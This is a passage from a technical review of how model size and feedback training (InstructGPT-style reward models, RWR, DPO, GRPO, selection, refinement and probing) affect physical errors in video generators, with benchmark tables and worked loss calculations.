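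The table gives scores out of 100 before and after this treatment. PhyGround is a benchmark that rates videos continued from a single picture. The last column also includes VideoPhy-2.

| Parameters | PhyGenBench | Physics-IQ Verified | PhyGround | Average gain, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 49.0 → 52.5 | 32.8 → 34.7 | 66.7 → 66.6 | 3.24 |
| 16 billion | 61.7 → 71.0 | 40.2 → 43.4 | 65.2 → 69.9 | 6.22 |
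| 64 billion | 66.0 → 70.2 | 45.9 → 50.0 | 68.7 → 69.0 | 5.02 |

Before the treatment, scores on PhyGenBench and Physics-IQ Verified rose with each increase in model size. The Physics-IQ rise is more convincing because that score does not depend on a judge. On PhyGround, though, the 16-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the smallest one. The gains also got smaller. Going from 4 to 16 billion parameters added 12.7 points on PhyGenBench, and going from 16 to 64 billion added 4.4.

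On PhyGenBench's mechanics prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, CogVideoX1.5-5B scores 38 and the untreated 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 model scores 64. These scores weaken the 2024 conclusion that progress in video models hardly improves how they depict mechanics. However, the two models differ in many ways besides size.

On some tests, the treatment made up for a fourfold difference in size. The treated 16-billion-parameter model beat the untreated 64-billion-parameter model on PhyGenBench and PhyGround, but not on Physics-IQ. It also beat the treated 64-billion-parameter model on PhyGenBench, but by only 4 points out of a possible 480.

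Better training captions explain only part of these gains. For the 16-billion-parameter model, expanding the prompts and listing errors to avoid raised the PhyGenBench score from 61.7 to 67.3 without any training, higher than the 64-billion-parameter model scored without these changes. Further training raised the smaller model's score to 71.0. An expanded prompt can also state the outcome that Meng's team deliberately left out, and the test then measures both whether the model can follow a description and whether it can predict how an egg behaves.

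The same question applies to this model's VideoPhy-2 results. The share of videos that matched their prompt rose from 66.3% to 76.0%, while the share that looked physically right fell slightly, from 90.2% to 89.0%, so the whole gain on that benchmark came from better instruction following. By subtraction, VideoPhy-2 also accounts for more than half of the average gain of the smallest and largest models.

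The smallest model gained least from the treatment, perhaps because it was less able to use long descriptions, but three sizes are too few to tell. For Wan 2.1, using a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a commercial one to write the training captions preserved 6.8 of the 7.1 points gained and cut spending on outside services from about $24,000 to about $120.

### Which errors fall with size

Video models improve most clearly at following instructions as they grow. CogVideoX's gain of 0.14 is the largest effect of model size in Meng's tests, and human raters found the same gain. Mistakes in the training captions probably limit this improvement.

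Ordinary measures of picture quality can't show much about visual artefacts. All six generators in Principia scored around 0.8 on VBench, including both the 2-billion and the 14-billion-parameter Cosmos models. A larger model may still draw hands or lettering better, but average scores this close would not show it. Improving picture quality also does not improve the physics. When Meng's team used a program to sharpen videos from the generator Vchitect 2.0 and smooth their motion, its VBench score rose above Kling's, but its physics score stayed at 0.45.

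The effect of size on dynamics depends on the kind of motion. In Principia, the larger models in both families were better at sliding, rolling and swinging but slightly worse at collisions, in which one object has to pass its momentum to another. Meta's robot models were also uneven, with different tasks becoming possible at very different amounts of compute. An overall physics score can rise while one kind of motion gets worse, so a developer who needs a particular kind has to test it separately.

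There is little evidence on object permanence, meaning whether things continue to exist, even though much of the 2024 argument concerns vanishing objects. None of these size comparisons gives a separate rate for objects that appear or disappear. Bansal's raters found that violations of the conservation of mass and momentum were among the most common errors, and one example is a Sora video of a juggler in which the number of oranges changes. In Yuan's tests, models differed most on the law of continuity over time.

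The examples that Thozhiyoor and colleagues describe for the two Wan 2.2 models suggest that the larger one may do better. The smaller model added a third ball to one scene, lost a ball in another and turned rolling cylinders into different objects. The larger model mostly got heights, distances and timings wrong, although its sliding blocks still changed shape. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often either model loses an object. They are consistent with the driving experiments, in which only the largest model kept its scenes coherent to the end.

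No published study appears to compare different sizes of the same video model on violent, sexual or otherwise harmful content. The benchmarks above cover only physics and adherence to prompts. Language models did not become less toxic as they grew, so there is little reason to expect size alone to make video models less harmful. A video model that follows instructions better would presumably also follow harmful ones better, unless its developer had removed harmful material from the training data or trained the model to refuse. Comparing commercial generators would not isolate the effect of size, because their developers can also block prompts and finished videos, and a test would measure those filters together with the model.

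## How feedback is used to correct video models

Judgements of generated videos can come from people, vision-language models, automatic scores, or the environment, as when a robot follows a video and drops the cup. Developers can use these judgements to retrain the model, which changes its weights (the parameters it learned in training) and so affects every video it makes afterwards. They can also use them to reject or revise a single video without changing the weights. Most of the retraining methods come from work on language models, where the usual example of their success is InstructGPT.

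### What people preferred about InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by further training three sizes of GPT-3 in three stages. First, 40 contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. Then the contractors ranked several generated answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

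The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives the preferred answer the score r₁ and the other answer r₂, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With scores of 2 and 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the model had the scores the wrong way round, the loss would be 1.31.

In the last stage, the language model does not simply maximise the score r. It maximises

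r − β × log(p / p₀)

where p is the probability it now gives to its answer and p₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began. An answer that has become ten times as likely therefore costs 2.3β. This penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

The contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instructions being followed.

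These figures measure preference on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing and another 11% for brainstorming. The original GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task. When a prompt asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. So people probably preferred InstructGPT largely because it followed instructions. Some of the gain also came from the first stage of training, which uses written examples rather than judgements of the model's output.

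Other errors changed less, or only under some conditions. In tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the source text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers and GPT-3 in 41%, averaged over the model sizes. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Bias did not improve. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic output than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, no less without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. A video generator trained with feedback to follow prompts more closely could well produce more harmful video when a prompt asks for it.

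The reward model predicted only 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it had learned from, and 70% of those made by other contractors. A reward model this inaccurate can evidently still improve the model trained with it, which is encouraging for video, where good reward models are hard to find.

### Accepting and rejecting generated clips

Furuta and colleagues tried this kind of training on videos of moving objects. Their generator has 3 billion parameters split between two networks. The first, with 1.6 billion, generates 16 frames of 24 by 40 pixels, and the second enlarges them to 192 by 320. The team trained both on the 160,000 clips of people handling objects, then used feedback to adjust only the first. The feedback could therefore change where a bottle goes, but not how the second network fills in the details.

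The team took 120 prompts from the five difficult kinds of movement and generated 128 videos for each, 15,360 in all. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, eight images from each video together with the prompt, and it output one word, accept or reject. They instructed it to check whether the motion was coherent and physically accurate and whether the task was complete. The instructions were a little confusing, since they included both rejecting a video for the slightest error and not being too strict.

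The team compared two ways of learning from these verdicts. The first is reward-weighted regression (RWR), which multiplies the ordinary denoising loss by the reward r:

loss = r × ‖ε − ε_θ‖²

Here ε is the noise added to a generated video and ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise. If an accepted video counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, this amounts to normal training on the accepted videos, and the rejected ones have no effect.

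The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses an accepted and a rejected video together. Let a be the model's denoising error on the accepted video and b its error on the rejected one, and let a₀ and b₀ be the errors of the model before this training. The loss is

loss = −log σ(−β × [(a − a₀) − (b − b₀)])

DPO uses the same function σ as InstructGPT's reward model but needs no separate reward model. The team set β to 5,000, so tiny changes in the errors noticeably change the loss. If both errors are 0.1000, the loss is 0.69. If the error on the accepted video falls to 0.0999 and the error on the rejected one rises to 0.1001, the loss drops to 0.31. DPO makes the model better at denoising good videos and worse at denoising bad ones, so it is less likely to generate bad ones. Furuta and colleagues derive both losses from one objective. Like InstructGPT's objective, it rewards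 high scores and penalises moving away from the original model.

They also tested rewards from automatic scores. HPSv2 predicts which images people will like, and the optical flow score measures the speed of the fastest-moving parts of the picture. The table shows the share of videos each judge accepted, including for 40 prompts kept out of the feedback training.

| Feedback training | People, all prompts | People, new prompts | Gemini, all prompts | GPT-4o, all prompts |
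|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.38% | 18.13% | 52.66% | 44.45% |
| On generated videos, ignoring the verdicts | 21.09% | 13.44% | 53.83% | 45.45% |
| RWR, Gemini's verdicts | 31.09% | 23.44% | 56.41% | 46.80% |
| DPO, Gemini's verdicts | 34.06% | 28.13% | 56.17% | 46.21% |
| RWR, optical flow | 24.06% | 10.00% | 55.86% | 44.82% |
| DPO, optical flow | 26.17% | 24.06% | 54.06% | 45.29% |
| DPO, HPSv2 | 26.02% | 25.00% | 54.69% | 44.90% |

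Gemini's verdicts worked best with both methods. In the control (second row), training on the model's own videos without judging which ones to keep helped little, and it did harm on new prompts.

The gains on new prompts, the ones a user would notice, are smaller. The human percentages correspond to eight rated videos per prompt, or 320 per model across the 40 new prompts. People accepted 58 videos before training, 75 after RWR and 90 after DPO. The improvement from RWR could be partly chance, but DPO's is more convincing. All the figures may be somewhat higher than they would be for typical videos, since the team averaged over the top 8 of 32 videos per prompt and reported the best of the last five saved versions of each model. Picture quality, measured with VBench, did not improve.

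People found a much bigger improvement than Gemini's ratings showed, even though the training used Gemini's ratings. Errors in those ratings would explain this. If Gemini accepts 78% of the videos that people find good and 46% of those they find bad, it would accept about 53% of videos when 19% are good and about 56% when 31% are good, which is what happened with RWR. Under the same assumption, about 29% of the videos Gemini accepted for training would be good, compared with 19% of all the videos. Most of the examples that RWR treated as correct were therefore probably wrong, and the model improved because they still included a larger share of good videos than the full set.

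The biggest gains came in scenes with several objects and scenes of falling, which the team thinks are relatively easy for a vision-language model to judge. One failure remained after feedback training: the drawer opens, but the bottle opener is never put inside.

The team ran a second round, in which the improved model generated new videos for Gemini to judge. Gemini's acceptance rate rose again with RWR, from 56.41% to 58.83%, but barely changed with DPO, from 56.17% to 56.25%. The researchers suspect that after one round of DPO the two videos in a pair were often equally good, so the model could learn little more from Gemini's verdicts.

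Before any feedback, Gemini already accepted more than half of the generator's videos in this experiment. On the same prompts, it accepted only 10.83% of videos from CogVideoX-2B and from the small version of Wan 2.1. Furuta and colleagues saw no sign that feedback improved open models like these, and attributed this to the models' lack of prior knowledge about moving objects. They therefore trained their own generator on footage of the kind of movement they wanted to improve. Their result shows that feedback can make a model more reliable at what it already does fairly often, but not that feedback can teach a model a movement it has hardly learned.

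### Learning from a robot's successes

Soni and colleagues combined several kinds of correction in VideoAgent. They built it on AVDC, an existing system that works out a robot's commands by estimating how each part of the generated picture moves between frames.

The first addition is refinement, in which the generator receives its own earlier video as an extra input and produces a new version. It can repeat this several times. The same network generates the first video and refines it, and an additional term in its training loss trains it to refine. GPT-4 Turbo checks whether each version is coherent, obeys physics and completes the task, and the robot uses the first version that passes. GPT-4 Turbo is prompted to treat accepting a bad video as a more serious mistake than rejecting a good one, because accepting a bad video leads to a failed attempt.

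The second addition is to train the generator further on the videos that led to task success when the robot followed them in a simulator. This is close to RWR with a reward of 1 or 0, except that the reward comes from the simulator instead of a judge.

The third, replanning, also appears in one version of the baseline. When the robot stalls, the system generates a new video from the current situation and tries again.

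The main test was Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm does 11 tasks. Each system made 75 attempts per task. The paper's figures for retraining are higher than those on the project's website, which probably come from an earlier version of the experiments.

| System | Success, paper | Success, website |
|---|---|---|
| AVDC | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| With refinement | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| With refinement and one round of retraining | 31.2% | 23.2% |
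| With refinement and two rounds of retraining | 38.2% | 26.4% |
| AVDC with replanning | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| With refinement, retraining and replanning | 53.7% | 50.0% |

Refinement by itself achieved little. It raised the number of successes from 162 to 184 out of 825, but closing a faucet accounts for 26 more successes (from 9 to 35), so the other ten tasks together had four fewer. Success fell on basketball, opening a faucet, pressing a handle and assembly. Refinement alone therefore does not support the statement by Soni and colleagues on the project website that VideoAgent consistently outperforms the baselines on all tasks. In a second simulator, where a robot looks for objects in a home, refinement raised success from 31.3% to 34.2%, which is about 7 more successes in 240 attempts and could easily be chance.

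More detailed feedback helped somewhat. When the refinement network also received GPT-4 Turbo's verdict, success on Meta-World rose from 22.3% to 23.8%. When it received a written description of what was wrong and how to fix it, success rose to 26.6%. Unlike an accept or reject verdict, a description can identify the specific error, such as a missing colander.

Refinement looked better on videos of real robots. People judged 50 videos from each system and accepted 42% of AVDC's and 64% of VideoAgent's. An average of automatic quality scores rose only from 2.16 to 2.20 on a much larger sample, so those scores either did not reflect the improvement or measured something else. This test did not involve running the robots.

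According to the paper, two rounds of retraining added 15.9 points to refinement, but by the website's figures they added only 4.1. Replanning produced a larger gain than either figure, raising AVDC from 19.6% to 43.1% without any change to the generator. This suggests that a robot has less need of a perfect video when it can look at the result and try again.

Learning from successful attempts requires the system to succeed some of the time. On the hammer task, neither AVDC nor VideoAgent with refinement alone succeeded in any of 75 attempts, and after two rounds of retraining the success rate was only 1.3%. The outcome of an attempt also does not always reflect the quality of the video. An attempt may fail despite a good video because the motion estimate was poor, or succeed despite a flawed one because the error occurred away from the gripper.

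In *Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning*, Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the retraining loop to robot arms. Their system, SILVR, starts with a video model trained on a small, general set of demonstrations. It attempts a new task, updates the video model on the experience it collects, and repeats. They report that this worked both in simulation and on real arms. They acknowledge that SILVR assumes a reasonable success rate at the start, though a model trained on internet video may help it reach that rate. They used AnimateDiff for this partly because it took little compute to run, and expect that newer generators with better picture quality could help more. In a setup like this, a better pretrained model makes feedback more useful, so scaling can complement feedback.

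### Reward models and online reinforcement learning

Success on most text-to-video prompts can't be checked automatically, and asking people to judge every new video is slow. Developers have therefore trained reward models for video, as Ouyang's team did for text. People rate one set of videos, and the reward model learns from those ratings to score any number of new videos.

*Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes how a team used human ratings to train a video generator. Annotators rated videos the generator had made, and the team trained it on the preferred and rejected ones with a form of direct preference optimization (DPO). According to the report, this improved visual quality. But the ratings apply to videos generated before the training, so they become less informative as the generator changes. The team proposes training a reward model on the human ratings, which could also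 score newer videos.

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) develops a video reward model and three ways to use it. Flow-DPO and Flow-RWR adapt the two losses above to flow models, a common variant of diffusion in which the network predicts the direction from noise to clean video. Flow-NRG uses the reward during generation, without changing the model's weights.

A reward model also makes online reinforcement learning practical. In online training, the video model generates a few videos, receives scores, and changes its weights slightly before generating more, so the feedback is always about its current mistakes. Furuta's team worked mostly offline, generating all the videos before training on them. They decided against online training in 2024 because of the cost of querying Gemini, the lack of a standard video reward model, and the instability of the available algorithms.

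Since then, developers have adopted an algorithm from language models called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of the PPO algorithm behind InstructGPT. The model generates a group of videos for one prompt, and each video i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates how far each video is above or below the average of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

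If a judge accepts one video in a group of four, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The accepted video gets 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the accepted video more likely and those that led to the others less likely, with a limit on how much each update can change the model. GRPO therefore also uses the rejected videos, which RWR ignores when the reward is 1 or 0.

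The reward is a single score for the finished video, and every denoising step that produced the video receives the same reward. If a video is good except for a spoon that vanishes near the end, the algorithm receives a low score that doesn't identify the spoon as the problem. It needs many scored videos to find what the low-scoring ones have in common.

A group in which every video fails provides no training signal, because all the rewards equal the average. Gemini accepted 10.83% of CogVideoX-2B's videos. At that rate, about 40% of groups of eight would contain no accepted video if all prompts were equally hard. In practice some prompts are much harder than others, so groups without a success would be concentrated among the movements the model most needs to learn. A graded score avoids this problem if it can distinguish a bad video from a slightly better one.

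Flow models present another difficulty because, in their usual form, the same starting noise always leads to the same video, so there are no alternative steps for the algorithm to make more or less likely. The survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025) describes how a method called Flow-GRPO solves this by rewriting generation as a stochastic differential equation, which adds randomness to the steps. The model can then produce different videos from the same noise, and training can favour the variations that score well.

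*DanceGRPO* (2025) applies GRPO to both diffusion and flow models, for generating images from text and videos from either text or a starting image. It reports substantial improvements in visual fidelity, motion quality and agreement with the text. DanceGRPO's rewards cover aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, and motion, according to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*. None of these directly measures whether an object persists or a collision conserves momentum. A reward for motion may reduce static scenes, but there is little reason to expect it to stop a cup from passing through a hand.

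Researchers have started to look at errors that this kind of training could leave uncorrected or cause. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a later survey, cites ConsistentRFT, a method that, judging by its paper's title, is meant to reduce visual hallucinations in the reinforcement training of flow models.

A formula, such as Principia's score for two sliding blocks, could in principle be used to reward correct physics directly, but two blocks that slide down together at an impossible speed would also satisfy that score. A developer would need several such formulas to rule out the easy ways of scoring well with incorrect physics, and each would apply only to scenes where software can find and follow the right objects. The sticker colours in the Rubik's Cube experiments would make a more complete reward because they describe everything that matters in that scene, but few real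 scenes are so simple.

### Correcting videos without retraining

The simplest correction at generation time is to make several videos and keep the best. People judged 19.38% of the videos from Furuta's generator to be good before feedback. At that rate, if all prompts are equally hard, eight attempts at a prompt would include at least one good video 82% of the time, and a user could find it by watching all eight.

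Selection works less well with an automatic judge. If Gemini accepts 78% of good videos and 46% of bad ones, as assumed earlier, then generating videos until it accepts one takes about two attempts on average, and the accepted video is good 29% of the time. That is close to the 31% that RWR reached by retraining on the same kind of verdict. Selection requires extra videos and verdicts every time someone uses the generator, while retraining is done once. Furuta's feedback training took half a day, not counting the time to make and judge the 15,360 videos, compared with four to five days for the original training.

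Refinement differs from selection because each attempt starts from the last one. This can preserve what was already right, such as the position of the robot's arm, while changing what was wrong, but it can also preserve the error. In one test, VideoAgent's success rate at closing a faucet rose from 24.0% to 58.7% over five refinements, but success fell on other tasks, so refinement does not always improve a video.

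Guidance intervenes even earlier, at each denoising step. The program uses the reward model to push the unfinished video towards a higher score, so it does not have to complete a bad video before rejecting it. The reward model must be able to judge a video that is still mostly noise. Judging by the bouncing basketball in Wan 2.1, the program would have to correct motion very early in denoising.

A developer can also revise the prompt. Lu's team did this for Cosmos 3 by expanding the prompt and adding a list of errors to avoid. This is feedback only in a loose sense, because the list came from earlier knowledge of what goes wrong. Prompt revision is fully feedback when a judge watches the generated video and the next prompt addresses the errors the judge found.

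The table sorts the main examples by where the judgement comes from and whether it changes the weights.

| Source of the judgement | Changes the weights | Leaves the weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| People | DPO on human ratings (*Step-Video-T2V Technical Report*) | A user picks the best of several videos |
| Vision-language model | RWR and DPO on Gemini's verdicts (Furuta and colleagues) | GPT-4 Turbo decides when to stop refining (Soni and colleagues) |
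| Reward model or automatic score | GRPO on aesthetics, text and motion (*DanceGRPO*) | Guidance during denoising (*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*) |
| Environment | Retraining on successful runs (Luo and colleagues) | Replanning when the robot stalls (Soni and colleagues) |

A reward model trained on human ratings belongs partly in the first row because it reflects people's judgements, but it also adds its own errors. These errors matter more when the score is used to update the generator's weights than when it is used only to select videos. Selection is limited to videos the generator would have made anyway, while training can shift the generator towards whatever the score overrates.

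### Rising scores and worse videos

Furuta and colleagues observed this over-optimisation when they trained with DPO on HPSv2 scores. As training continued, the HPSv2 score rose while the share of videos that Gemini accepted fell significantly. The videos looked worse and showed the wrong events. PickScore, another measure that predicts which images people like, had the same problem.

Both scores were designed for still images, and the team summed them over the frames. The order of the frames doesn't affect the sum, so it can't penalise events that happen in the wrong order. A video of a drawer opening gets the same total as the same video played backwards. The sum may also stay high if a bottle disappears but the picture still looks attractive.

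In the results table, the model trained with HPSv2 and DPO still did better with people than the original generator, at 26.02% compared with 19.38%. The harm came from training for too long. A developer who watched only the HPSv2 score would see no reason to stop, so it helps to have a second evaluator that is not used in training.

Optical flow failed in a different way. With RWR, the average flow score on new prompts rose from 409.6 to 422.0, indicating more movement, but people accepted only 32 of 320 videos, down from 58. Some of the drop was probably due to overfitting to the training prompts, because training without any verdicts also reduced the number accepted, to 43. But the reward also counted any fast movement as good, including movement the prompt had not asked for.

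DPO's loss also has a loophole, because it depends only on the difference between the change in error on the accepted video and the change on the rejected one. In the earlier example, the errors moved from 0.1000 to 0.0999 on the accepted video and 0.1001 on the rejected one, and the loss fell to 0.31. If they instead rise to 0.1002 and 0.1006, the loss falls further, to 0.13, even though the model has become worse at denoising both videos. The model is now less likely to produce either one, and the loss does not show what it will produce instead. Checking the error on accepted videos separately would reveal this.

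Ouyang's team found a related problem in text, where reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests of reading and translation. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not fully restore performance on two reading tests, and it greatly reduced the reward. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed the losses on those two tests with little reduction in reward. A video developer could similarly keep training on real clips alongside the judged ones, because bottles in real footage stay where people put them, whether or not the reward model would detect their disappearance.

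## How far feedback can replace scale

The 2024 argument ends with a recommendation to use feedback because video models are hard to scale, but neither Furuta and colleagues nor Soni and colleagues tested whether feedback removes more errors than scaling would. Furuta and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on one generator with 3 billion parameters, trained on one collection of 160,000 clips. Soni and colleagues kept the network design of the system they built on and did not vary its size. A proper test would compare the errors that remain after spending the same budget on feedback and on a larger model or more footage.

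VideoAgent also combines feedback with additional data. Soni and colleagues started with 15 demonstration videos per task, five from each of three camera angles. Each round of retraining added 15 successful runs per task, so the first round doubled the number of examples. Some of the improvement may come from the extra examples. A third round brought almost no further gain. Collecting the runs can also take many attempts, about 1,500 for 15 successes on a task where 1% of attempts succeed.

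The closest comparison in the other paper is between feedback and the choice of training footage. Furuta and colleagues trained a generator on footage of people handling objects. As judged by Gemini, the gap between this generator and two open models, CogVideoX-2B and the small Wan model, was about twelve times as large as the gain from feedback with DPO. The true ratio is probably smaller, because people saw a much bigger improvement from feedback than Gemini did, and the generators differ in more than their training footage.

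### Comparisons with model size

Feedback can clearly make up for size in teaching language models to follow instructions. Ouyang et al. found that their contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times as large. No published study appears to have trained video generators of several sizes with and without feedback and compared their errors at equal total compute.

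The clearest case of feedback replacing size in video comes from *Can Test-Time Scaling Improve World Foundation Model?* (2025), which has a small model generate several continuations of a scene and keeps the one that scores best. Even a few extra samples improved most measures of quality, and the small model rivalled a larger one with roughly the same compute for generation. If the larger model has three times as many parameters, for example, the small one can make about three videos with the compute the larger one needs for one. The result concerns general quality, so it doesn't show that fewer objects vanish.

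Selection also depends on a judge that can recognize the good video. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) gives every selection method the same candidates, eight for each of 174 robot scenes in one test, and compares each method's choices with the best candidates available. It finds that a pool can contain much better videos that a usable judge can't pick out. For Furuta's generator, by the estimates in the previous section, eight attempts include a good video 82% of the time, but a video that Gemini accepts is good only about 29% of the time. The 2026 study also counts the compute used to check candidates. Some methods run the video model again for each check, so two methods that consider eight videos each can need very different amounts of compute.

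Other studies hold the model fixed and change only the feedback. According to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, NVIDIA trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 with reinforcement learning for 256 steps with a batch size of 32. That is about 8,200 examples if each batch entry counts as one, compared with about 200 million clips in the filtered training data. Reward scores rose by a large margin, and results also improved in human voting.

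But the reward model, VideoAlign, scores agreement with the prompt, motion quality and visual quality, none of which measures physics directly. *SoliReward* (2025) trained HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO twice, once with VideoAlign's motion score and once with its own reward model, built to detect physical errors and misshapen subjects. VideoAlign's score did little to reduce either kind of error. The specialised reward model did better on three measures, including VideoAlign's own motion score. The errors that feedback removed therefore depended on the choice of reward model.

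Feedback can also make a model worse. *Helios* (2026), which describes a fast generator for long videos, multiplied part of the training loss by exp(r/β), where r is VideoAlign's motion score and β sets how strongly that score counts. With β at 1, a video that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times the weight. Agreement with the prompt and visual appeal fell, and the videos flickered severely, so the final model omits this weighting.

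Lu's team got a 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 model to beat the untreated 64-billion-parameter one on two benchmarks, but its method included training on 183,000 clips and rewriting the prompts. Published results for different methods are hard to combine into a general answer. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of training methods applied after pretraining, collects many scores but warns that they aren't a ranking, because the studies use different base models, sizes and sampling budgets.

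### Physical information inside video models

An accept or reject verdict contains at most one bit of information, so the verdicts on all 15,360 videos in Furuta's experiment total less than two kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model what a moving bottle looks like. If this kind of feedback works, the model must already have nearly all the necessary knowledge, and the verdicts only make it use that knowledge more often.

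There is some evidence for such knowledge. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether a video generator's internal signals show if a video is physically possible. It used two collections, IntPhys and InfLevel, which pair possible videos with impossible ones. The violations include objects that vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another.

A generator normally turns noise into a video, so it has no record of the steps that would have led to a video someone else made. The team recovered these steps approximately by running the generator backwards. At each step, the model calculates a velocity v, which says how the unfinished video should change next. Generation adds this change, and the reverse procedure subtracts it:

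Z_earlier = Z_later − h × v(Z_later)

Here Z is the compressed video at some stage between noise and a clean picture, and h is the step size. After 100 steps the video has become noise, and running the generator forwards again reproduces the original with only minor flaws.

Along the way, the team recorded the output of every transformer block (a group of layers in the network) and trained a linear probe on each block's output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each signal by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. It can't compute the physics of a scene by itself, so it succeeds only if the block's output already contains the relevant information in a simple form. The team trained the probes on 60% of the videos and tested them on the rest.

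Probes for impossible events classified 81.27% of videos correctly on average when applied to the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model with input halfway between noise and clean video. Probes on a version of V-JEPA 2, which learns by prediction and does not generate videos, reached 71.36%. Probes on the compressed video alone were no better than chance. The generator must therefore compute something that makes impossible events easy to detect, even though it was not trained to detect them.

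The signals contain details of the motion as well as a verdict. Using Kang's simulated videos of falling balls, Esmati and colleagues recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators they tested. They also recovered its starting speed well, explaining 88% of the variation with Wan and at least 99% with CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B.

In Yuan's tests, judging videos by the same small Wan model's loss gave an error rate of 48%, which is close to guessing. The two studies used different videos, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a model can hold information about physics that hardly affects its loss. If feedback could make the generator use this information, it might reduce errors without new footage or more parameters.

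But the generator may not use the information that a probe can read. In Wan, the probes did best on block 22 of 30. When the team disturbed one block at a time during generation, disturbing the early blocks damaged physical plausibility most, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5. The team thinks the model establishes physical structure early and makes it easy to read only later. That is plausible, but the team measured the damage with the same probes, so the test is not independent of them.

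Recognising an error is also easier than avoiding one. The probe is given a complete video in which a ball has already vanished, whereas a generator has to produce the ball's motion without making that error. The test videos came from the same collections as the training videos, and generators' errors may look different from the ones in those collections.

The probe's readings were also fragile. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 57% when the team ran the generator backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, even though the original video was still recognisable. Esmati and colleagues describe their results as correlational and leave using these signals to guide generation for future work. Researchers could test the idea by training the generator with the probe's output as a reward. People would need to check the resulting videos, because the training might raise the probe's score without improving the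 physics.

### How often the model must already succeed

Feedback can reinforce a correct video only after the model has made one. If a model succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The table shows this chance for a group of 8 videos, as in some online training, and for the 128 videos per prompt in Furuta's experiment.

| Success rate | No success in 8 videos | No success in 128 videos | Average successes in 128 |
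|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 88% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 92% | 28% | 1.3 |
| 10% | 43% | about 1 in 700,000 | 12.8 |
| 50% | 0.4% | practically never | 64 |

At a success rate of 1%, more than a quarter of prompts would yield no successful video to learn from, even with 128 videos per prompt. At 10%, every prompt would almost certainly yield at least one.

This makes it puzzling that Furuta and colleagues saw no sign of improvement with open models. Gemini accepted 10.83% of the videos from two of these models, or about 14 in every 128.

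This may be because the successes came mostly from a few easy prompts, which would leave feedback nothing to reinforce on the hard ones.

Gemini's mistakes may also have hidden the signal. Suppose only 4% of the videos were good, and Gemini accepted 78% of the good ones and 8% of the bad ones. It would then accept 10.8% of all the videos, but fewer than a third of those would be good. The experiments with open models were preliminary, so neither explanation is certain. SoliReward later improved HunyuanVideo, an open model, so the failure was not general.

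### How accurate the judges are

Furuta and colleagues supported their choice of judge with a test in which Gemini preferred a real video to a generated one 90.3% of the time. This is easier than the task in training, where the judge must tell which of two generated videos shows the right event when both may have flaws such as blurred hands. In the test, Gemini could identify the generated video by any such flaw, even if the objects in it moved correctly.

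In the same study, Gemini's average scores agreed well with people's average ratings across 12 combinations of training method and reward (correlation 0.746), but the correlation across 160 individual prompts was only 0.231. Averaging over many videos cancels much of a judge's error, so a judge can be good enough to compare two models but poor at judging particular videos. The automatic scores were worse, with correlations of 0.163 for HPSv2 and 0.011 for CLIP, which measures how well pictures match a text.

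Soni and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's judgments with human labels on 36 generated videos. With the original instructions, its accuracy was 69%. It accepted 89% of the good videos, but only 65% of those it accepted were good. After the team instructed it to treat accepting a bad video as the worse mistake, 92% of the videos it accepted were good, but it accepted only 58% of the good ones. Leaving out a camera view that often cropped out the robot's arm raised accuracy from 75% to 79%. These figures are rough because each video accounts for almost 3 percentage points of accuracy.

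Judges have since improved, at least for some errors. *Non-penetrating World Models* (2026), which concerns solid objects passing through each other, compared four models' judgements with the majority verdict of three people on 269 videos. Of these videos, 44 contained a violation.

| Judge | Violations found | Flagged videos that really had a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 78% |
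| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 70% |
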